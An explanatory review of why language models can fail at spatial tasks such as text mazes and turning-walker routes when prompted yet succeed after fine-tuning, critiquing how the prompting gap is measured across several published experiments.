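# Abilities that fine-tuning reveals and prompting does not: spatial reasoning in language models

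## Prompting, fine-tuning and the gap between them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. People can get it to do a task by prompting it, which means describing the task in words and leaving the model unchanged, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further so that its internal numbers change. Researchers have found tasks on which a model fails under every prompt they try but succeeds after training on a few thousand examples. Several of these tasks are spatial, such as following a route on a grid, turning a shape, or working out which object is to the left of another. "Unpromptable" is a handy word for an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, but it has no settled definition and always depends on which prompts people tried. This matters in practice because people often test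 a model by prompting it, and a failure can then look like proof that the ability is missing.

### Base models and post-trained models

The fragments, called tokens, are words and parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and the training text at trillions of tokens. This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model. An algorithm runs the model over the text and keeps adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

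A base model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you." Given a question about a maze, it may produce a second question or the next line of a short story. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's output therefore need not be an attempt at the truth. Textbooks include wrong answers on purpose, followed by a note on the mistake, so a base model that continues "Question … Answer:" with a wrong answer may be doing exactly what pre-training optimised it for. They distrust right answers too, since a model can complete a syllogism correctly through a shallow habit of phrasing. This second worry seems smaller for freshly generated mazes, because no habit of phrasing picks out the open route.

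Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions or to reason. In instruction tuning, they supply pairs of an instruction and a good response, and train the model to predict only the response. In preference tuning, they supply a preferred and a rejected response to the same instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also classes reinforcement learning as post-training. A wrong answer from a post-trained model is better evidence of a real failure than one from a base model, because post-training pushed the model towards right answers. When someone fine-tunes a base model on mazes and compares it with the same base model under a prompt, part of any improvement may come from the model having learned to answer questions at all.

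### A spatial task in plain text

Here is a small maze like one a text-only test might contain. S is the start, E is the end, a dot is an open cell and # is a wall.

```
S . # .
# . # .
# . . .
# # # E
```

Which sequence of moves leads from S to E without entering a wall?

- A: right, right, down, down, right, down
- B: down, right, right, down, right, down
- C: right, down, down, right, right, down
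- D: right, down, right, down, right, down

The answer is C. All four options contain three moves right and three moves down, so each would end at E if there were no walls, and counting moves can't identify the right one. A person sees at a glance which cells touch, but the model receives the maze as one long row of tokens. If every cell and every line break is one token, the cell directly below another comes five tokens later, and the model has to infer from that distance that one is below the other.

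### What a prompt changes

A zero-shot prompt contains the legend, the grid and the question, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several solved grids before the new one. The model may learn from these examples while processing the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so nothing it learns carries over to the next prompt.

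*Deconstructing Spatial Complexity* (2026), a paper on navigation in grids, reproduces a few-shot prompt that describes a 10 by 10 world, defines each move as a change of coordinates, and gives three solved routes followed by a new one to solve. The first solved route stops at (3,3), one cell short of its goal at (3,4). This error may be only in the printed copy, but a flaw like it could lower a few-shot score without anyone noticing, and the score would then reflect the prompt as well as the model.

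A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to write intermediate steps before the answer. The weights again stay fixed, but the model computes each new token from the text so far, so it can use the results of earlier steps. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on mazes, 50 for each grid size. Their chain-of-thought prompt told the model to analyse the maze, look for paths and obstacles, compare routes, pick the shortest valid one and check it for walls. On 5 by 5 mazes written as a list of connected cells, Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5 reached 78% with this prompt but failed almost completely with the plain one, which on its own would have suggested that the model could not solve such mazes.

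### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on inputs paired with correct answers. For an input x and answer y, the algorithm computes a loss, −log p(y | x), where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves to the next example. The network's architecture and vocabulary stay fixed. At test time, the prompt can be zero-shot, with no worked examples, because the weights already encode what the model learned in training.

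LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a variant of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights fixed. A layer that multiplied its input h by a weight matrix W now computes (W + BA)h, and training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. Removing BA restores the original model. Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025), in *From Building Blocks to Planning*, used rank 64 on a model of 1.5 billion parameters that had to move, turn and resize shapes made of text characters.

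Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers to copy. The model writes an attempt o at a question, a scorer gives it a reward r(o), and training adjusts the weights θ to raise the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes this objective as J(θ) = E[r(o)]. The scorer can be a second network trained on human preferences or a fixed rule, such as a program that follows the proposed route and checks that it ends at point E. Training may change all the weights or, as in the work of Tahmasbi and colleagues, only the LoRA matrices. The method cannot improve the model if every attempt receives the same reward, because training then has no reason to favour one attempt over another.

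### Measuring the gap

The prompting gap compares the two routes on the same model and the same task:

prompting gap = accuracy after fine-tuning on n examples − best accuracy from any prompt of a stated class, within a stated search budget

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning depends on how thorough the search for the "best prompt" was and on n, the number of fine-tuning examples. The gap will usually be smaller if the prompt was the best of ten thousand from an automatic search than if it was the better of two written by hand. Fine-tuning on 50 examples is also a very different intervention from fine-tuning on 50,000.

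Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, measured this gap in Llama-8b, a small post-trained model from Meta. One task was to turn a list of coordinates into directions from the viewpoint of a walker who turns with each move. The model got 6% of the sequences right with one worked example in the prompt and 61% after LoRA training on 3,000 examples, a gap of 55 points. On an easier version, where directions stay fixed to the grid, accuracy fell from 69% with prompting to 57% after training, a gap of minus 12. Each test set had 100 items, so if the two runs count as independent, the drop is less than two standard errors and may be noise, while the 55-point gain is too large to be noise. However, their search for prompts was modest, comparing a few numbers and styles of examples and keeping what worked best.

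The fine-tuned score is not a ceiling either. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that a fine-tuned score in one prompt format does not usefully bound the score when the same information is laid out differently. The measured gap between prompting and fine-tuning can therefore be too small as well as too large.

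Guessing distorts the picture as well. If a test has four options per question, pure guessing gets 25%, and a score of 31% is much closer to nothing than it looks. The usual correction, with c for the score that guessing would get, is

corrected score = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Take an invented model on four-choice grid questions like the one above, so that c = 0.25:

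| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 31% | 8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 34% | 12% |
| After fine-tuning | 88% | 84% |

The best prompt is the chain of thought, so the gap is 88 − 34 = 54 points, or 72 on the corrected scale. A corrected score is the share of questions the model can do, if it guesses blindly at the rest. For the chain-of-thought prompt, that share is 12%, and a quarter of the remaining 88% of questions brings the total to 34%. With only 100 questions, a blind guesser's score has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the 31% would be unremarkable for a model with no ability. The correction hardly matters when the model must write out the route itself, because our maze has one correct route of six moves out of 4,096 possible sequences.

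A score well below chance suggests a problem other than a lack of spatial skill, because a model that only lacked that skill should do about as well as random choice. In the shape puzzles of Tahmasbi and colleagues, a policy that picked actions at random averaged a reward of 0.912 out of 2.7 on five-step puzzles. The model before any spatial training averaged 0.070, on a somewhat broader set. It may have kept repeating one action or written answers that the scoring program could not use.

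### Three explanations for the same gap

A gap of 54 points is compatible with at least three stories about what happened in training.

One possible explanation is that the ability was latent. On this account, the weights already contained the main components needed to track a position across rows of characters, and fine-tuning activated them when ordinary prompts did not. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues start from this possibility in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, noting that simple prompts often fail to bring out everything a model can do and that fine-tuning is a more reliable way to do so. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation.

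Fine-tuning may instead have taught the model the ability. In that case, the solved mazes it trained on contained information about how to solve mazes that its weights previously lacked, and the prompts failed because the model did not yet have the ability.

The model may have been able to solve mazes all along and only misread the format. It may have taken # for the path, or replied with coordinates when the scoring program accepted only a letter. This is a real risk with mazes drawn in text characters. *GraphWalk* (2026) includes a maze prompt which explains that the bars, plus signs and dashes around the cells are for display and not part of the maze. Without that explanation, a model could mistake a border for a wall and fail a maze it is able to solve. Strictly speaking, this is a latent ability too, but it deserves separate treatment because one clearer line in the prompt is often enough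 to fix the problem, and because we learn very little about spatial reasoning from a gap that closes this way.

The scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical zero-shot performance, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. In their account, a model learns format quickly because format contains little information, and the rapid improvement early in training is easy to mistake for a new skill. More than one explanation can also be true, each accounting for part of the 54 points. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how few examples are enough to produce the gain. The distinction matters in practice because someone with a small budget may be able to bring out a latent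 ability, whereas teaching a missing one requires more data.

### Why failed prompts cannot prove the claim

A single working prompt is enough to show that an ability can be prompted, but calling an ability unpromptable is a claim about every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and no search could test more than a negligible fraction of them.

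Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous essayist then experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, summarized this as a rule: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* makes the same point about a model that answered "one" when asked how many eyes the sun has. Wrong answers mean least when they come from base models like GPT-3, so the rule should apply less strongly to post-trained models, but it still applies. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) documents many questions that newer models get wrong in the original wording and right in at least one paraphrase.

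That last kind of result needs care, because a prompt can also work by luck. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. Choosing one prompt for a whole test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 1,000 prompts are tried on the same 100 four-choice questions with a model that guesses at random, the best prompt will score around 39%. To refute the claim, a prompt must therefore work on new questions. The model must also solve the problem itself, since a prompt that contains the route through the maze being tested shows only that the model can copy.

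Calling an ability "unpromptable" is a checkable claim if it means that no prompt within a stated class and search budget brought the ability out. For example, it could mean that none of 2,000 prompts of up to 500 tokens raised accuracy above 35% on 1,000 fresh mazes. An untried prompt might still do so.

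## Spatial tasks where training succeeded and prompting failed

Published experiments on spatial tasks report large gains from training, in one case from zero to over 90%. They vary in how strongly they support the claim that training revealed abilities prompting could not. Some teams compared several prompts before training, while others seem to have used only one. The training examples also nearly always show the answer format along with the spatial skill, so some of the gain may come from learning the format.

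### Mazes

Dao and Vu (2025), in *AlphaMaze*, report the largest gap. They started from two small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its much larger model R1. The mazes were 5 by 5 grids written in tokens that Dao and Vu designed. Each cell has one token for its row and column, one for the walls around it, and one that marks it as the start, the target or blank. The model has to reply with tokens for up, down, left and right. This format makes the task easier than a maze drawn in # signs and dots would, because the coordinates show which cells touch.

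The test has 100 mazes: 50 that take one to four steps, 40 that take five to eight, and 10 that take nine to thirteen. Neither model solved any of them. Dao and Vu then trained the smaller model on 500,000 other mazes with worked solutions, and it solved 86 of the test mazes. Half of the worked solutions went straight to the target. The other half contained a wrong path, a note that it had reached a dead end or gone in the wrong direction, a reset, and then the right route, so that the model would learn to recover from mistakes.

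A round of reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) raised the score from 86 to 93 mazes out of 100. In GRPO, the model writes several attempts at the same maze, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average. Attempts earned points for correct steps and also for format, meaning valid movement tokens and properly marked reasoning. This second gain is about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, so it may be partly due to chance.

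The 86-point gain from supervised training is far too large to be luck, but the starting score of zero is hard to interpret because Dao and Vu print no prompt for the untrained models. A reader can't tell whether anyone explained the maze tokens to them, showed them a solved maze, or let them reason at length. If equal numbers of the easy mazes needed one, two, three and four steps, someone who knew only the length of each route and guessed the moves would solve about four of them. The untrained models did a little worse than that and often wrote nonsensical or incomplete sequences of moves, so at least part of the gap looks like a failure to handle the format.

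In the same experiment, Dao and Vu trained the smaller model to write out the whole route at once, with no reasoning in between, and this version also solved none of the mazes. They conclude that the task requires step-by-step reasoning. That may be right for the longer mazes, but a model trained on correct routes should at least have learned what a valid move looks like, and so should have solved some one-step mazes by chance. A fault in that training run or in its scoring seems about as likely as a real inability.

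Dao and Vu add that the original R1 can solve such mazes when given a very long context, although they give no score. If so, prompting could elicit the ability in the large model, and it was lost when DeepSeek made the small ones. Training on half a million worked mazes would then be closer to teaching the missing ability than to eliciting it.

*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) reports a maze experiment with a better-documented starting point. The model was Gemma3, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google that accepts images and text. Given a picture of a maze, it had to describe the route from a walker's viewpoint, using only "go forward", "turn left" and "turn right". The researchers trained it on 47,800 mazes ranging from 3 by 4 to 5 by 5 cells, with prose solutions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written around the known correct moves. With text-only reasoning, its success rate on 500 new mazes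 of the same sizes rose from 5.8% to 70%. The average share of the route it completed before its first mistake rose from 24% to 88%.

The prompted score comes from one template, which defines the three actions and the answer tags but includes no solved maze. A solved maze might have helped, because the template's wording is ambiguous. It defines "turn left" as rotating left before moving forward, which a model could reasonably take to include the move, but the reference answers always list "turn left" and "go forward" as two separate actions. A model that found the right path but left out the extra "go forward" would probably fail every maze with a turn. OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 also stayed below 20% on this task.

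Still, format can explain only a little of Gemma3's gain, because the researchers happened to run a good control for it. An image reaches the language model through a connector, a small module that converts the output of the image encoder into vectors the language model can use. When the researchers kept the connector frozen and trained the rest of the model on the same mazes, success reached only 9.4%. That model had seen the correct format tens of thousands of times, so learning the format was evidently worth a few points at most. With the connector trained for one pass through the data, success was 26.8%, and with two passes it was 70%. Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, went from 15.2% with a frozen connector to 82.4% with a trained one. (It has no untrained score, because it followed the instructions too poorly to produce consistent answers.)

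The training mostly changed how Gemma3 processes images of mazes. With the connector frozen, the model often confused left and right. A prompt can't change the connector, so this is plausibly a gap that prompting alone would not close. But the result is little evidence of whether the language part of Gemma3 could plan a route. Testing that would require giving the untrained model the same mazes as text, with the walls listed.

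### A walker who turns

Sidhu and Hockenmaier avoid the problem of images by giving Llama-8b tasks that use coordinates on a grid. One task, describing a route for a walker who turns with each move, produced the 55-point gap reported above. Their prompted baseline is the most careful of the group. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with several solved examples but no reasoning, and prompts with one example that spelled out the reasoning.

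The choice of prompt mattered a great deal. When Llama-8b had to work out where a turning walker ends up in three dimensions, it scored 36% with no example, 20% with several examples without reasoning, and 47% with one example that included reasoning. Qwen-7b, a similar model from Alibaba, did worse with the reasoned example on the two-dimensional version, scoring 9% compared with 56% with no example. Sidhu and Hockenmaier used the reasoned example for every model in their main comparison, so they report 9% for Qwen-7b there. They did not train Qwen-7b, but if they had, the gap between prompting and training would have looked 47 points larger than it was. They also did not try several reasoned examples, an obvious candidate for a better prompt.

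For Llama-8b, the gains after LoRA training were large on most tasks:

| Task | Prompt in the main comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final position of a turning walker, 2D | 33% | 82% |
| Final position of a turning walker, 3D | 47% | 96% |
| Compass directions into left, right, forward, back | 9% | 99% |
| Where an object is, as seen by the viewer (overlap score) | 46 | 87 |
| Naming a shape from its blocks (overlap score) | 23 | 93 |

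The untrained model's score for shapes rose to 30 when the prompt listed the blocks in a more code-like notation. The overlap scores give partial credit for answers that get some of the terms right. Learning the format could raise them more than the exact scores, particularly for shapes. Untrained models often described a structure in vague words such as "platform" or called a cube a square, and training on 3,000 reference descriptions would correct that vocabulary even if the models got no better at geometry.

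That objection doesn't apply to the routes. Llama-8b scored 69% on the easier version, where directions are fixed to the grid and answers take the same form, so it could write a route in the required form. It scored 6% when the walker turned, presumably because of the only new difficulty, keeping track of which way the walker faces. The prompted models' written reasoning supports this. They often worked out a new heading correctly, then ignored it on the next step and went back to the fixed directions of an ordinary graph. When asked for the walker's final position, even the much larger Qwen-72b got every one-step path right but only 12% of four-step paths.

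Sidhu and Hockenmaier first trained on correct answers alone, and navigation performance fell. It improved when they added generated reasoning to the training answers, recording the heading and position after each move. AlphaMaze similarly failed when trained on routes alone and succeeded when the routes came with step-by-step reasoning. In both cases, the successful training data contained a written procedure for the task. A model that learns the procedure from 3,000 demonstrations may have had no latent ability to do the whole task, only the ability to carry out each step.

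A side experiment by Sidhu and Hockenmaier strengthens that suspicion. They also trained every weight of Flan-T5-large, an older Google model with fewer than a billion parameters. Its score on the turning-walker routes rose from 0% to at least 90%, well above Llama-8b's 61%. It would be surprising if so small a model already had this skill, so it seems that a few thousand examples can teach the task. The even smaller BART-base stayed at 0% after training, so the starting model matters too.

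None of this makes the task unpromptable in general. Google's Gemini-3-Pro solved all the navigation tasks from a prompt.

### Drawing maps and learning single moves

Unlike the maze and route experiments, which used the same task for training and testing, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained on one task and tested another in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*. This largely removes the worry about answer format. Their data consist of short descriptions of the relative positions of up to eight objects, using eight directions such as "above" or "lower left". From a description, a model can either draw a map in text characters or answer a question about two of the objects. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, with LoRA on 4,000 drawing examples and no questions.

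After training, the model placed 67.9% of the described relations correctly in its drawings, up from 29.2%. Its accuracy on the questions also rose, from 75.0% to 82.2%, even though it drew nothing when answering them. With 1,000 test items, that gain is nearly four standard errors. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same arrangements of objects in reverse, from finished map to description. Its accuracy on the questions fell slightly, to 73.7%. So seeing more spatial text was not enough, and something about having to build the map seems to have helped.

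The prompted baseline gave every model five solved examples, which is a reasonable default but not a search for the best prompt. A model that correctly answers 75% of eight-way questions from a prompt clearly has the ability, and training made it more reliable. The drawing score of 29.2% is closer to a real prompting failure, and five examples should have made the map's format clear. Some of the improvement could still come from neater spacing, since an object placed one column off counts against the drawing.

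In one comparison, telling the untrained model to draw a map before answering lowered its accuracy from 75.0% to 66.6%, because its maps were mostly wrong and it relied on them. Giving it a correct map in the prompt raised accuracy to 83.7%, slightly above the trained model's 82.2%. The untrained model could already reason from a correct map but could not reliably draw one. A prompt could supply what training added, but someone else had to make the map.

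Tahmasbi and colleagues also trained a model on a component of a task before training it to use that component. In their puzzles, the model has at most five actions to make a shape match a target. They first trained a small version of Qwen on 12,000 examples that each needed exactly one action. Then they froze those weights and used GRPO to train LoRA matrices on whole puzzles. During this second stage, the model saw an updated picture of the shape after every action.

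| Training | Average reward (maximum 2.7) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.070 |
| Single actions only | −0.068 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.626 |
| Single actions, then reinforcement learning | 2.457 |

If the researchers had stopped after training the model on single actions, they would have found no benefit. The skill may not have shown in full puzzles because the input in that first stage told the model which kind of change to look for, whereas in a full puzzle it has to choose for itself. The first stage still helped, since reinforcement learning got much further from that starting point than from the original model. A low score after fine-tuning, like a failed prompt, therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill.

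The baseline was a single long prompt that described the three kinds of change and listed the permitted answers but included no solved puzzle. Random actions score about 0.9, so roughly a third of the rise from 0.070 to 2.457 requires only valid and varied answers, not spatial skill, but random actions can't account for the other two thirds.

### Questions about photographed scenes

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, also struggle with spatial reasoning. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can predict the result of a change that no picture shows. The model sees several photographs of a room and reads about a change, such as someone moving an object or rotating the whole layout. It then answers questions about where things are relative to each other, how far apart they are, or what is now hidden from view. The benchmark has 3,862 questions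 about 182 real rooms. People score 87.2%, the best of 21 models scores 58.0%, and guessing scores 25.9%.

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, scored 34.0% before training. After supervised training in stages on questions generated by the same method as the test questions, it scored 65.7%, higher than any of the much larger commercial models scored when prompted. Corrected for guessing, its score rose from 11% to 54%.

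All the models received a prompt that told them to reason step by step, and a separate comparison found no consistent benefit from such prompts. This is stronger evidence than a single untested prompt would provide, but the prompts did not include solved examples or explain the viewpoint conventions. The conventions matter here. The untrained Qwen model got 39.3% on questions about direction as seen from the camera, but only 16.2% on questions about direction as seen from one of the objects, where guessing would get about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that it answered many of these questions from the wrong viewpoint. It could evidently follow the answer format, since it beat guessing on the camera questions.

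Models also fell back on a fixed frame of reference in the task with the walker on the grid. It is unclear whether training taught the model when to use the object's viewpoint or how to do the rotation needed to work it out. If the model could already do the rotation, one clear sentence or a single example in the prompt should recover much of the loss, but otherwise neither would help much.

Training on spatial examples has not always been enough. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, used photographs in which the objects stay the same and only their positions change, such as from under a table to on top of it. All 18 models they tested did poorly. BLIP, which other researchers had already fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, got 56%, against 99% for people. Kamath and colleagues then tried fine-tuning on spatial examples, but this did not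 solve the problem. Those models are far behind current ones, and the result now matters mainly as a reminder that a failed round of fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability can't be learned, just as a failed prompt doesn't prove that it is missing. Different data or a different part of the network might have made the difference, as the connector did for Gemma3.

### How far the gains transfer

A model that has learned something general about space should do better on tasks that look different from its training data. AlphaMaze does not test this, because all its mazes come from one generator, have the same size and use the same tokens. Llama-8b's scores on the coordinate grids also provide little evidence about transfer, because each test closely matches a set of training examples.

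Gemma3 did face larger mazes than it had trained on. On 200 mazes of 6 by 6 cells, training raised success from 0.5% to 8%, that is, from one maze to sixteen. Next to the 70% on familiar sizes, this looks like a collapse, and it is tempting to conclude that the model had learned small mazes by heart. The lengths of the routes suggest a milder reading. A 6 by 6 maze in this set takes about 23 actions on average, against fewer than 11 for a 5 by 5 maze, and one wrong action spoils the whole route. If every action has the same independent chance of being wrong, that chance is

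error per action = 1 − (success rate)^(1 / number of actions)

The figures in *Latent Sketchpad* then give:

| Maze size | Average actions | Success after training | Implied error per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 | 6.8 | 93% | 1.1% |
| 3 × 5 | 7.8 | 85% | 2.1% |
| 4 × 4 | 7.9 | 79% | 2.9% |
| 4 × 5 | 9.0 | 59% | 5.7% |
| 5 × 5 | 10.6 | 34% | 9.7% |
| 6 × 6 (not in training) | 23.0 | 8% | 10.4% |

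The error rate per action rises steeply across the maze sizes the model trained on, then barely changes at the new size. The 5 by 5 error rate predicts about 10% success on routes of 23 actions, and the model got 8%. This estimate is rough, since real errors are not independent and using an average ignores the variation in route length. But it gives no sign of a sudden jump in errors beyond the training sizes. Per action, the model seems to do about as poorly on larger mazes as on the largest ones it trained on.

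Tahmasbi and colleagues also tested transfer by no longer updating the picture. The model saw only the original shape and a list of its past actions, and had to work out the current state. The model with both stages of training still earned 1.717, while the one trained only by reinforcement learning fell from 1.626 to −0.216, slightly below the untrained model. Both had trained with updated pictures. Apparently the single-action training taught the model something about what each action does, whereas reinforcement learning alone taught it to react to the current picture. Even the better model tended to lose track of the current state after the first few actions, and at the fifth it gained less than random choice would have. The shapes and actions were the same as in training, so the test shows transfer only to a harder version of the same puzzle.

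Huang and colleagues ran the widest tests, on three older sets of spatial questions written by other researchers. None uses maps drawn in text. In StepGame, the model must work out the direction between two objects from a chain of relations. In task 19 of bAbI, it must find a route between places, and in SpartQA, it must answer complicated questions about scenes described in fuller natural language.

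| Training | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Drawing maps | 64.8% | 34.8% | 69.8% |
| Describing maps | 48.8% | 28.5% | 70.7% |
| Both | 63.3% | 38.4% | 75.5% |

The jump on SpartQA is the most striking result and probably the least informative. Training to describe maps lowered accuracy on the researchers' own questions and on StepGame, yet it raised accuracy on SpartQA by 44 points, as much as training to draw them. An improvement in spatial skill should not produce that pattern. It seems more likely that any training of this kind made the model's answers easier to score, or stopped it from doing something that lost points. The prompts for these three sets contained no examples, unlike the five-example prompts for the researchers' own task, which would leave more room for such problems. Huang and colleagues suggest that SpartQA differs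 because it depends more on parsing complicated language, which could explain some of the difference.

StepGame is better evidence. On the same 1,000 questions, training the model to draw arrangements raised its score by about 10 points, while training it to describe the same arrangements lowered its score by 6. If format explained the gain, both kinds of training should have helped. The gain is modest compared with the 39-point improvement in drawing itself, but it is the clearest sign in these experiments that training on one spatial task improved reasoning on another.

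Results from vision-language models suggest that training on some spatial tasks does not always help with others. Li and colleagues tested 21 models, including six vision-language models that other teams had already trained specifically for spatial tasks. These six scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, close to guessing and below every general-purpose model in the comparison. Format may again explain part of this. One of the six got 0% on questions that require naming every object that would move along with another, although random answers get 11%. But format is unlikely to explain the whole result, because most of the other questions have ordinary fixed options. The six models had learned to read spatial relations from pictures, and that training helped them little in predicting how the relations would change. However, the Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained on their own questions did improve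 on average across six other benchmarks.

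## Better prompts, other input formats and stronger models

Most of the gaps described so far come from small models and short searches for a prompt. Instead of fine-tuning, other researchers have reworded the prompt, changed the layout of the problem or used a stronger model, and some of their gains are as large as those from training. These results are evidence against the general claim that prompting cannot bring out spatial reasoning. They are weaker evidence about any particular model, because nearly all the models that succeed have had a great deal of training beyond text prediction.

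### Redrawing the grid after every move

A model that has only the original grid and a list of moves must work out its position again at every step. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, tried to avoid this by adding one sentence to the prompt: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." They call the method Visualization-of-Thought.

In their route-planning task, the prompt shows a map made of emoji squares, with a house as the start, an office as the destination, and a road between them. The model writes its first move, such as going right to the end of the road. It then redraws the whole map in text, with a mark for its new position or for the path so far. It picks the second move, redraws the map again, and continues until it reaches the office. If x is the problem, z_i is the i-th move and v_i is the drawing that follows it, the model samples

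v_i ~ p(v | x, z_1 … z_i, v_1 … v_{i−1})

z_{i+1} ~ p(z | x, z_1 … z_i, v_1 … v_i)

Each move therefore depends on a drawing of the current state. If the drawing is right, the model no longer needs to work out its position from earlier moves.

Wu and colleagues compared this prompt with "Let's think step by step" on OpenAI's GPT-4, without solved examples in either case.

| Task | Items | Step by step | Redrawing |
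|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a whole route | 496 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Name the next move on a partly finished route | 2,520 | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Choose the orientation of a puzzle piece | 796 | 54.2% | 63.9% |
| Find a landmark on a 3 by 3 map described in words | 200 | 54.0% | 59.0% |

The first three gains are too large to be luck, but the fourth could be. All are small compared with the 55 points Llama-8b gained from training on the turning walker's routes. A score of 14.7% is also poor for a task people find easy, especially since the scoring program skipped illegal moves instead of failing the route.

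Poor drawings limited GPT-4's accuracy. On whole routes, it drew a map after every move in about 1% of its answers with the step-by-step prompt and in 96% with the new one. But its final drawing was correct only 26% of the time on the navigation tasks and 24% of the time on the puzzle pieces. When the drawing was correct, GPT-4 gave the right answer in 65% of cases on the navigation tasks and 77% on the puzzle pieces.

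Small changes in wording also mattered. When the researchers deleted the word "reasoning" from their sentence, GPT-4 often answered before drawing the map, so the map could not help. When they asked for ASCII art on the landmark task, the share of answers with a drawing after every step rose from 20% to 98.5%, and accuracy rose from 59% to 62.5%. So even the better column of the table understates what GPT-4 could do with the right prompt.

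Smaller models gained little or nothing, though Llama3-70B improved on every task except the puzzle pieces. Llama3-8B, the same size as the model that Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained, went from 0% to 0.2% on whole routes and lost one or two points on naming the next move. Huang and colleagues' untrained Qwen model also did worse when told to draw a map first. Asking for a drawing only helps a model that can already draw reasonably well, and small models may lack that skill.

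### StepGame after its errors were corrected

Prompting can also fail because the test contains errors. In StepGame, the set of direction questions on which Huang and colleagues tested transfer, a story can chain ten sentences that each place one object relative to another. A program writes the stories from 214 sentence templates supplied by crowdworkers, and it bases the official answer on the relation each template is supposed to express. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) found in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* that 14 of the templates express a different relation. For example, one template for "A is to the right of B" puts B to the right of A.

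These few templates affect many questions, because one bad sentence is enough to spoil a story. They appear in 7.6% of one-sentence stories and 54.3% of ten-sentence stories. The rise comes from accumulation, since if each sentence has an independent 7.6% chance of being faulty, about 55% of ten-sentence stories (1 − 0.924^10) contain at least one faulty sentence. In a second set of stories with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the figure reaches 74%.

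A faulty sentence does not always change the answer, but when it does, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong. Such errors could create an apparent gap between prompting and fine-tuning where none exists. A model fine-tuned on StepGame sees the faulty templates with their official answers and can learn which relation each template stands for in the dataset, whereas a prompted model has only the ordinary meaning of the words. These errors are less likely to explain the result from Huang and colleagues, because they trained on other data and gave all their models the same questions.

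Li and colleagues repaired the templates they could and removed sentences generated from the others. On the corrected questions, Davinci, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, had more trouble combining sentences than reading them. It misread only 2 of 200 single sentences. When it translated the stories into symbols and a separate logic program combined them, the two together answered 998 of 1,000 questions correctly. When Davinci did both jobs itself, from a prompt with five solved examples, it got 22% of the ten-sentence stories right.

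Their chain-of-thought prompt gives the steps for following it. The model finds a sentence that mentions the current object, restates it as a plain relation, and adds the matching offset to the object's coordinates. Suppose that in a story B is to the right of A, and C is above B. The model puts A at (0,0), B at (1,0) and C at (1,1), and concludes that C is to the upper right of A.

This can still fail if the model picks a sentence that leads away from the target. The researchers therefore adapted a method called tree of thoughts, in which an ordinary program calls the model many times and keeps track of several partial chains. In each round, the model proposes the next object for every chain, then rates the longer chain's chance of reaching the target as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". The program keeps the three best chains and stops when one of them reaches the target. The model then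 computes the coordinates along that chain as before.

Averaged over stories of three to ten sentences, their figures come to:

| Model | Solved examples, direct answer | Chain of thought | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27% | 30% | 34% |
| Davinci | 24% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 79% | 90% |

GPT-4 was tested on only 20 questions per story length, or 160 in all, but its rise of 42 points is still far larger than chance would explain. The further gain from tree of thoughts is about 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent. The last column overstates the ability of the two weaker models, because GPT-4 built the chains for them.

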